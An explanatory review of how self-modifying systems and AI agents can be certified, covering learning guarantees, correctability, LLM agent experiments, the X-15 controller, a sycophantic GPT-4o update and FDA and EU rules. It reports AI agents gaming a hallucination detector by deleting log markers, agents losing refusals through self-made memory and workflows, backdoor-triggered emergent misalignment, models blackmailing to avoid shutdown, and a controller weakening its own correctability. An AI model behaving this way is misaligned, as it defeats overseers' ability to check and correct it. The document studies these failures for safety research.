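A good score on past cases carries over to new ones only if the range of models the learner can choose from is small relative to the amount of data. One measure of this range is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for controllers that open a valve below a single pressure threshold and shut it above. Some threshold opens the valve at 5 bar and another shuts it there, but none shuts it at 5 bar and opens it at 7. A controller that could store a separate order for every reading would have no such limit. It could match any record of past orders perfectly,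 including the mistakes, and learn nothing about readings missing from the record.

The main theorem by Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is that learning guarantees survive self-modification only if one limit on capacity covers every model the agent can reach. A change can raise the agent's score while also raising its capacity, and they prove that some agents will keep accepting such changes until no amount of data is enough for the guarantee. Unlike the main theorem, that proof relies on giving the agent a bonus for capacity itself, which few designers would want to do.

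An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Large neural networks often do well on new cases even though they could have memorized their training data. Wang and colleagues accept that this can work for one model, but argue that risk builds up when an agent expands its capacity hundreds of times.

Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if

- the new version's error on separate validation data is lower by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the possible error in each measurement and τ is the improvement required;
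- its capacity stays under a limit that the designers set before seeing the validation data.

If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.08. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least 0.02. The designers can reuse the same validation data because the capacity limit lets one calculation cover all the permitted models.

The rule also caps the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.30 and no permitted model can get below 0.10, the agent can make at most ten improvements of 0.02. This makes Scrivens's demand for unlimited improvements look less natural, at least for a fixed task, where only ten may be worth having. But the rule controls average error, which isn't enough for a tank that must never burst, because a new controller could make fewer mistakes overall and still make a more serious one.

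In a small experiment, agents tried increasingly complicated formulas for sorting examples into two classes. The training set had 150 examples, with 35% of the labels flipped at random. The Two-Gate agent ended with an error of 0.350, about as low as any formula could get with so many wrong labels. An agent that accepted every increase in capacity that didn't raise its training error ended at 0.409. This second agent had neither the capacity limit nor the validation test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of ordinary validation.

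### Remaining correctable

Tests of present behavior can also miss the loss of correctability described earlier. Wang and colleagues (2026) call an agent *teachable* if, after any changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still use corrections to change its later decisions. They argue that safety requires teachability as well as acceptable present behavior.

For example, suppose each correction from an operator lowers the valve controller's threshold by 0.5 × *w* bar, where *w* is a weight that starts at 1 and that the controller can edit. Corrections lead to more stalls downstream, so the controller raises its expected score by cutting *w* to 0.01. Its threshold is still 6 bar, and it passes all the old tests. But one correction now lowers the threshold by only 0.005 bar, so the operator needs 100 corrections to do what one did before.

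In this example, the change is to how the agent learns. Wang and colleagues describe two other changes that could have the same result. An agent might simplify its internal concepts until it can no longer represent a distinction that a correction depends on, such as the one between persuading and deceiving. Or it might adopt a rule of rejecting any change to itself that gives people more influence.

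A small classifier trained on artificial data illustrates the idea. One copy stopped training at a preset limit on the total size of its steps, and the other continued to more than twice that limit. Both then received the same limited set of corrections, and the researchers measured how much each improved on correction examples it hadn't seen.

| | Stopped at the limit | Kept training |
|---|---|---|
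| Total step size | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Ordinary test accuracy | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of parameter change | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, while the benefit of correction fell by about 12%, or 23% per unit of parameter change. A third copy, which stopped training just past the limit, had results between those of the other two. The differences are in the direction Wang and colleagues expected but are much smaller than the spread in the results. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy illustration, which seems right. The classifier also never modified itself, since the copies differed only in how long they trained.

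One could therefore object that this is ordinary continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as their data change. Researchers in that field already know that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new things, and they have methods for restoring it, such as resetting some of the units.

Wang and colleagues concede that some self-modifications fit the description of continual learning, but they reply that continual learning usually treats the learning procedure as fixed or as something people control from outside. If the agent can change, bypass or choose among the procedures that keep it able to learn, a certifier has to examine those procedures too.

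This is a good reason to certify more than current behavior, but only for agents with that kind of access, and few have it today. For a model whose developers control all its training, the objection seems correct. Their experiment also used such a model, so it doesn't support the part of the argument specific to self-modification.

Wang and colleagues propose checking teachability directly. Before accepting a change, a gate outside the agent's control could give the modified agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how far its behavior moves. If the behavior moves too little, the gate rejects the change. For the valve controller, one correction would expose the cut in *w*, since the threshold would fall by 0.005 bar instead of 0.5 bar.

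This is a test of behavior after a correction, despite the paper's claim that safety is not a behavioral property. Like other tests, it has limits, because an agent might respond well to the corrections in the test and poorly to the one that people later need. It also doesn't specify who may give corrections. An agent that accepts them from anyone would be easy to corrupt, as the attempts to plant instructions in assistants' memories suggest.

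## Experiments on language models and self-editing agents

Researchers have also tested language model agents before and after changes to their memory, code or weights to measure how their behavior changed. The results apply to particular agents and tests, but these agents are far larger than the classifier in the teachability experiment, and some of them made the changes themselves.

### Memory

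In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended or harmful behavior without any attacker. They looked for it in agents' memory, tools, workflow and weights.

In one memory experiment, Shao and colleagues had a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and record strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful programs with and without those notes in its context, using the same weights both times.

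The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Successful attacks rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because about a quarter of the responses with the notes were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The notes came from ordinary bug fixing, yet they changed how the agent handled a completely different kind of request. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the advice in the notes from the effect of filling the context with talk about code.

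Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. Deleting the memories should recover all 45, since nothing else had changed.

A second experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they received. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Across the 40 cases, seven leading models never acted unsafely without the records but did so 71.8% of the time on average with them. The instruction to treat memories as references reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the misleading records by hand, so these figures don't estimate how often an agent would collect such records in normal use.

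In another experiment, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated conversations and was tested on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with high ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this change. This was a single simulation with few test queries, but it shows that one event can change an agent's later decisions.

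### Tools and workflow

To test tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. In the second, careless use of the same tool was dangerous, for example because the archive contained a file path leading outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In some cases the saved tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool but skipped a necessary check.

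The experiment did not measure the agents' safety before self-improvement. An agent that wrote new code for every task might be just as careless, so the experiment shows that agents reuse their mistakes but doesn't establish that self-improvement made them less safe.

Agents can also adopt tools that other people wrote. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The highest refusal rate was 7.28%, and GPT-4o refused one sample (0.27%). Adding an instruction to assess a project's safety first raised refusals to about 69% in the two models for which the paper gives figures, but those models still did not refuse nearly a third of the malicious projects.

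The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model. It started with a single call and ran for 20 rounds on programming problems. The best arrangement wrote three answers independently and then chose among them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though nothing about this arrangement looks dangerous.

Some simple arithmetic may account for most of this. Suppose each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always prefers an answer that isn't one. The whole system then refuses only if all three answers are refusals:

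0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This is close to the measured 5.6%. The calculation assumes the three answers are independent, which they wouldn't be, because some requests are more alarming than others. But it shows how a system's refusal rate can fall sharply while the model inside it refuses just as often as before. The selection step also favored detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed text to simulate the communication.

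| Part changed | Measure | Before | After | After adding a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The two experiments used different models, so the rows don't show whether memory or workflow matters more.

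### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agents in the tool experiments added to their software, but the agents in Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, rewrote it. The system starts with one programming agent, which consists of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
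2. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The new agent takes a programming test.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, progress slowed early, which suggests that better agents also made better edits.

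The new code still helped when the model was replaced, but the gain varied widely between models. The score rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. A certifier has to test the code and model together, because the effect of changing one depends on the other.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and monitored its performance and code changes. The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of safety. Even if the 80 agents were independent and monitoring would have caught every harmful one, finding none would be compatible with a rate of harmful agents of up to about 4%. The agents weren't independent, since each one inherited code from its parent.

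The benchmark scores also measured only programming ability. One feature the system discovered was making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, much like the workflow that lowered refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment. If refusals also fell here, the scores wouldn't have shown it.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal, which was to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool calls and their results. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote these out instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

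To help detect imaginary tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the detector concluded that the model was imitating a call. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. The detector could then no longer find imaginary calls, but the model still made them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. It came from a line of agents that had tried measures such as deleting imaginary results from the model's text.

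The agents couldn't see the detector while modifying themselves, but they could edit the code that supplied its input, much as a controller might recalibrate the gauge that an interlock relies on. Hiding the detector still helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. A log written by the surrounding environment, which the agents couldn't edit, would have prevented this particular way of cheating.

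The machine also had a fixed part, because agents couldn't change the archive or the procedure for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Other designs shorten the time between changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a problem.

### Agents that supply their own judge

An agent can get misleading results by writing a bad detector as well as by tampering with one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes an experiment with SEAR in which an agent explored a simulated environment and saved what it learned for later use. In one run, the agent saved a program for judging whether an attempt had succeeded. The program later labeled 699 attempts successful, but 91% of them, or roughly 636, had not succeeded.

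That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the saved judge reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Those two runs differed by 8 percentage points, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the judge caused. But the damage could build up, because an agent that stores a failure as a success may repeat whatever it did.

A larger experiment suggests that this wasn't one unlucky run. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents developed strategies for video games and wrote the tests for those strategies. All 35 combinations of model and game with valid results ended with a score of at least 0.70 on the agent's own tests, but in 15 of them the final strategy did worse than random play. Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and later edited it away, and their tests changed to match the new mistakes. The second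 group is especially worrying for a certifier, because an inspection halfway through would have found a working system.

Freezing the judge prevents the agent from rewriting it, but a frozen judge can still become less accurate. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image-generating models that learn from their own ratings. As the generator changed, a frozen judge agreed less and less with an external panel. The researchers then updated the judge between five rounds of training, using its own labels. Each update improved agreement only briefly, and the highest correlation reached in a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19. A learned judge is reliable only on the kinds of behavior it learned to assess, whereas the mechanical interlock avoids this problem because a reading of 8 bar means the same thing whichever controller is running.

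*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, concludes that the harm from their errors depends less on how common the errors are than on whether the system in training can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a system can learn to exploit consistent ones. The evidence is fairly narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies used models from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical.

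A test that the agent doesn't control can make it much less risky to accept repeated changes. The robotics review describes an experiment in which one AI agent kept revising the software around a robot agent. Accepting every revision made performance worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised success on new simulated tasks from 51% to 67%. In another simulation, a system that adopted retrained versions only after verifying an improvement reached 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for one that retrained on a fixed schedule. Both experiments measured success at tasks, not safety, but they show that whether performance declines under repeated modification depends partly on the rule for accepting changes.

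### Narrow training with wide effects

When engineers raise the valve's threshold from 6 to 7.5 bar, they can list every reading at which the valve will respond differently. Nobody can make such a list for a change to a language model's weights, because the same weights contribute to its answers on many subjects.

Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained themselves. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model alternate between inventing programming problems and solving them. Every model gave fewer safe answers after self-training. They also repeated the training on two models with 7 billion weights, checking safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas the customer service agent had changed suddenly.

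The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In another experiment, a computer-operating agent practiced on tasks based on its recent failures. Afterward, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

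The best-known example of a narrow change with wide effects is *emergent misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the models seem to have learned from what the examples implied about why it was written.

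Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The models' wider misbehavior appeared only when the trigger was present, so an ordinary test could have missed it. Shao and colleagues, who study self-improving agents, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the insecure examples deliberately, whereas a self-improving agent may become less safe without anyone selecting harmful data.

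The effect of an update also depends on the model that receives it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good conduct. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. A certifier who inspected only the latest training data would miss this difference.

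It doesn't seem safe to assume that an update to a model's weights changes only the actions it targets. Sometimes little else changes, but choosing training examples aimed at one kind of action doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test for wider effects.

### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

The same uncertainty affects training meant to make models safer, where the problem is often that the effects don't spread far enough. In earlier tests, Claude models in fictional dilemmas had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared several ways of training models out of this behavior, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

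In the first experiment, Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the three tests used to measure its misconduct. In every example, the AI had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. The average rate of misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then had the model answer similar dilemmas with extra instructions, for example to be transparent and respect social rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, the model still always declined to misbehave, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on the answers produced with the most effective instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when every training set had exactly 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Examples of the same good choices had very different effects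 depending on the reasons given for them.

But the improvement didn't carry over to a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases like the test risky, because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, had a blackmail rate close to zero. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differed in other ways.

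A different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself never had to decide whether to misbehave. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples matched the results of 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on the separate audits.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%, so training on situations unlike the test wasn't enough by itself. Explaining the reasons wasn't enough either, since the test-like examples with explanations hadn't improved the audits. The advice examples combined explanations, situations unlike the test,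 and careful rewriting, and the experiments don't completely separate the effects of the three.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved anything like blackmail. These figures come from a different starting model and measure than the 22% above. They aren't sure which features of the stories matter.

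Both kinds of training in these experiments change the model's weights by teaching it to produce text, so the experiments don't quite compare changing a model's actions with changing its cognition. The "reasons" in the training examples were explanations addressed to the user, not records of internal reasoning. A model could learn to write good explanations that play no part in its decisions. The main evidence against this is that its decisions also improved, in tests that looked nothing like the advice.

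Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic about how broadly such training changes behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's general assessment, not the result of one experiment. It is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempts failed in the same way. Together, the two accounts suggest that wide effects are possible but that developers can't count on them.

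Lindsey also says that a model's reasons may become harder to learn from what it writes, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### Measuring how far a change reaches

Few experiments count how many of an agent's decisions a change affects. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) did so for an agent tested on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The agent's results vary from run to run, so the paper first measured this variation by making a change that did nothing, and about 8% of outcomes still differed.

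They then made three real changes that had passed the agent's approval check. On 50 tasks, these altered the outcomes of 17% beyond the normal variation, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 27%. This isn't a failure rate, since an altered outcome may be better or worse, but a certifier who retested only a few of the tasks could miss many of the effects.

In the same experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the earlier agent exactly, but a newly generated reversal of the change did not.

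These figures can't be combined into a general rate at which self-modification makes agents unsafe, because the studies used different agents, changes and tests, often chosen because the researchers expected to find a problem. For example, the fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% is strong evidence about one agent with one set of notes, but only weak evidence about agents in general.

The experiments also cannot establish that safe self-modification is impossible. The agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments changed to do better at their tasks, and no gate rejected the changes that reduced refusals. The attempted remedies were mostly an extra sentence or two of instructions, so their limited success is weak evidence about stricter gates. Experiments can test only some of the permitted ways of changing an agent, while an impossibility proof would have to cover all of them, as theorems about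 computability do for the systems they describe.

A single system that stays safe through many changes is enough to refute a claim that none can. SafeJIT, whose proof is renewed for each added feature, does this for memory safety. The evidence on the conduct of language models is more tentative. Kutasov and colleagues gave further training by reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had been trained on the constitutional documents. The benefits of the documents lasted, and the models' alignment continued to improve. However, the further training was aimed at making the models harmless, so it threatened their earlier training less than a long period of training to raise programming scores would. The developers also controlled all of the training, and the models didn't modify themselves.

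A better test would let an agent change itself many times and measure its safety after each change. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for humanoid robots that keep changing after deployment. They propose tracking a "safety-regression rate" over the robot's whole history, along with how quickly it adapts and how much it forgets.

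## Deployed systems and the rules of regulators

Nobody has yet tracked a robot as it changed itself over years, but other systems have changed in service after passing formal checks. The organizations behind two of them, an experimental airplane and a chatbot, have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Regulators have begun to write rules for products that change after sale.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

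The X-15 was a rocket-powered research airplane that flew from 1959 to 1968 and sometimes reached the edge of space. At high altitude the air is so thin that moving the tail surfaces hardly turns the airplane, while lower down the same movement turns it sharply. A controller with one fixed setting therefore tends to respond too weakly at high altitude or too strongly at low altitude.

One of the three X-15s had a controller, the MH-96, that changed its own setting. It compared the rate of rotation the pilot had asked for with the actual rate, and moved the tail surfaces roughly in proportion to the difference:

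tail movement = gain × (requested rate − actual rate)

With a gain of 0.5, an error of 2 degrees per second moves the tail by 1 degree. A high gain makes the airplane follow the pilot closely, but too high a gain makes each correction overshoot, and the controls start to oscillate. The MH-96 kept raising its gain until it detected small oscillations in its own output, and lowered it when the oscillations passed a preset level.

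NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller gained approval. Its first seven flights, beginning in December 1961, were acceptance tests. Engineers removed every known or suspected fault before the fifth flight and used the remaining three to demonstrate the system to the customer. The controller met all its performance specifications. Because the gain changed throughout each flight, the engineers had accepted a fixed method of changing it rather than any particular value.

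Nine pilots then used the controller on 58 more flights. NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. During reentry, it damped most of the airplane's swaying before the forces on it built up, which the fixed-gain controllers usually failed to do.

The same flights showed that a large command could push the electronics to their limit, and that the resulting signal hid the oscillations that should have lowered the gain. The gain then rose further, until the tail surfaces were swinging back and forth as fast as they could move. Because these surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the airplane briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

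The gain's fixed maximum didn't prevent the problem. Any threshold up to 7 bar is safe for the valve controller at every pressure, but the X-15's highest safe gain depended on air density. A gain the airplane needed at the top of its flight could therefore make it unstable a minute later.

On November 15, 1967, the airplane carried a new motor-driven probe in a pod on the right wingtip. The probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and NASA (2015) reports that its designers had judged it acceptable for all flight conditions. In the thin air higher up, electricity arced from the motor and disturbed the airplane's control and navigation systems.

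Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The arcing began a minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet. The airplane drifted off its heading, and at 10:34:01 the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported a spin. The airplane came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the controller began to swing the control surfaces at their maximum speed, and the airplane started to break up 17 seconds later. Adams died in the accident.

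NASA's 1971 report attributes the breakup to the loss of damping and control, which let the violent motions that followed the spin continue. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to the forces that the swinging surfaces created. In both accounts the controller contributed but didn't start the chain of events. Barshi and colleagues think ground staff could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission when they first saw signs of malfunction. Adams was also supposed to switch off the MH-96 when changing to manual control, and they think doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations.

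The controller's design had barely changed since its early flights. According to the 1971 report, the only functional change in the whole program was the removal of two functions before the tenth flight. The new probe invalidated an assumption about the controller's surroundings, so its approval would not have remained valid even if the software had stayed the same.

### Could a better controller have saved the flight?

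*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes a simulation of the airplane and its controller. The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effect in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated airplane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top, and went into a spin, and the controller's gain began to oscillate. Unlike the real airplane, it never recovered from the spin. The simulation also didn't reproduce Adams's rocking the wings too far during a planned maneuver; the simulated maneuver stayed within normal bounds.

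Dydek and colleagues then tried a modern adaptive controller that is proven stable under stated assumptions. It combines fixed settings for different flight conditions with an adaptive part. It also estimates how much of the current error is due to the tail surfaces reaching their limit, and adapts only to the rest. This is a sensible change, because the earlier controller misread its signals when it hit a limit. With the same simulated fault, the new controller recovered and completed the flight.

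They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a controller of this kind. That goes beyond the evidence. They had no flight recordings from the crash, and the 80% loss is their guess at the disturbance's effect. Their model limits how far the surfaces can turn, whereas NASA's accounts put more weight on how fast they can turn. The simulation makes it plausible that a better method of adapting would have helped, but it can't establish what would have happened to Adams.

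The X-15-3 accident influenced how engineers think about adaptive control. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes how the field first pursued better performance, then turned toward proofs of stability after some sobering lessons.

It is weak evidence, however, about whether adaptive controllers are more dangerous than fixed ones. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96. If the single fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of its happening on one of those 65 would have been

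65/199 ≈ 0.33

So even if the controller had made no difference, there was a one-in-three chance that it would have been aboard.

### An update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

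The update had passed four kinds of check, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes:

- automated tests of mathematics, programming and conversation;
- conversations with experienced staff, who judged how the model behaved;
- safety tests, mostly of harmful requests and of high-stakes subjects such as suicide;
- a trial with a small number of users.

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it after the automated results were good and trial users liked it.

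The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The same problem arose with the two linked tanks, where rules that were safe separately became unsafe when combined.

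Another weakness, which OpenAI doesn't spell out, is that the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial even if its advice was bad, so the trial provided little independent evidence about the quality of the advice.

OpenAI watched early use of the updated GPT‑4o for two days and by Sunday had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Keeping the old version made the repair quick, much as the backup controller does in the Simplex architecture, but restoring a model doesn't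 undo decisions people made on its advice.

The developer made this change. GPT-4o didn't edit its own weights or choose its own rewards, so the case is direct evidence about how a company approves new versions and only indirect evidence about self-modification. A system that changed itself and went through the same checks would have passed them for the same reasons.

OpenAI's published account also doesn't include a measurement of how much more sycophantic the new version was, or an estimate of how many people were harmed. It describes no experiment in which OpenAI removed the changes one at a time, so the exact cause of the problem remains uncertain.

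OpenAI has since begun adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioral problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the numerical results look good. The new tests address a known failure. The promise could matter more, because an expert's unease may be the only warning of a failure that has no test yet. Keeping the promise will also delay some good updates, since such unease is often mistaken.

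### Changes approved in advance

OpenAI set its own rules for releasing GPT-4o. In the United States, the maker of a medical device has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and normally has to submit a new application for significant changes to an approved device. A maker that retrains its software several times a year could therefore need a new application each time.

Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has provided an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in an application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, changes consistent with it need no further application. By the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for a device that uses AI should contain:

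- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and installing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

An early example is Caption Guidance, ultrasound software that helps medical staff without specialist training take usable images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, together with its maker's plan for future changes. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis nearly three years later.

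To see what the parts of a plan do, suppose a company sells a program that detects irregular heartbeats and expects to retrain it for new sensors. Its plan might contain the following, with invented numbers:

1. **Changes.** The company may retrain the program on recordings from new sensors. The program will still detect the same condition in the same kinds of patient.
2. **Methods.** The company will keep the test recordings separate from the training recordings. A new version must detect at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in 400 recordings that contain them, with no more false alarms than before. If it fails, the current version stays in use.
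3. **Impact.** A version that does better with new sensors might do worse with old ones, so the company will test both and report the results separately.

The engineers who certified "any threshold up to 7 bar" had in effect written a plan of this kind, and they used algebra to show that every permitted change was safe. The heartbeat company can't do the same, because nobody can list in advance the weights that retraining will produce. Its plan describes a procedure and a test, so the FDA would be approving an update process as well as a range of versions.

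The guarantee then depends on how reliably the test rejects inadequate versions. A version that detects only 93% of irregular heartbeats has about a 7% chance of passing the test above. If the company trained ten such versions and gave each a fresh test, the chance that at least one would pass is about one half. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the passing score and how many attempts the plan allows.

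The statute also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval for an inadequate product by promising to improve it. The unchanged version also serves as an acceptable fallback, provided the maker keeps it available and its surroundings haven't changed too much.

The other safeguard limits which devices makers can use for comparison. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. Under the statute, only the version that the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate, not later versions produced under a plan. Otherwise, a maker might compare version 10 with version 9, and version 9 with version 8, while small losses added up. Tětek and colleagues' chain of successors declined in this way because each version had to meet only the standard of the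 one before.

Some such chains can still form. The FDA can clear a new device by comparing it with an older one, and the new device can then become a predicate itself. But the FDA reviews each step of that chain, whereas it doesn't review each change made under a plan.

The FDA may also require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended after a change. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), most obviously when the plan doesn't cover it.

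A plan like this might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which would have passed if the plan had contained only OpenAI's existing tests. But the plan would have had to list the new reward as an intended change, and a reviewer reading it in advance might have asked what happens when a model learns to seek approval. Much of a plan's value seems to come from prompting such questions early, because once the plan is in force, each new version has to pass only the tests chosen at the start.

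### European rules on modification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

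The Act has a separate rule for systems that keep learning after sale. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. For example, if the documentation lets a valve controller raise its pressure threshold to at most 7 bar, the controller would keep its assessment after raising the threshold to 6.5 bar. Raising it to 7.5 would require a new assessment, because the provider hadn't planned for that change and the tank could now burst.

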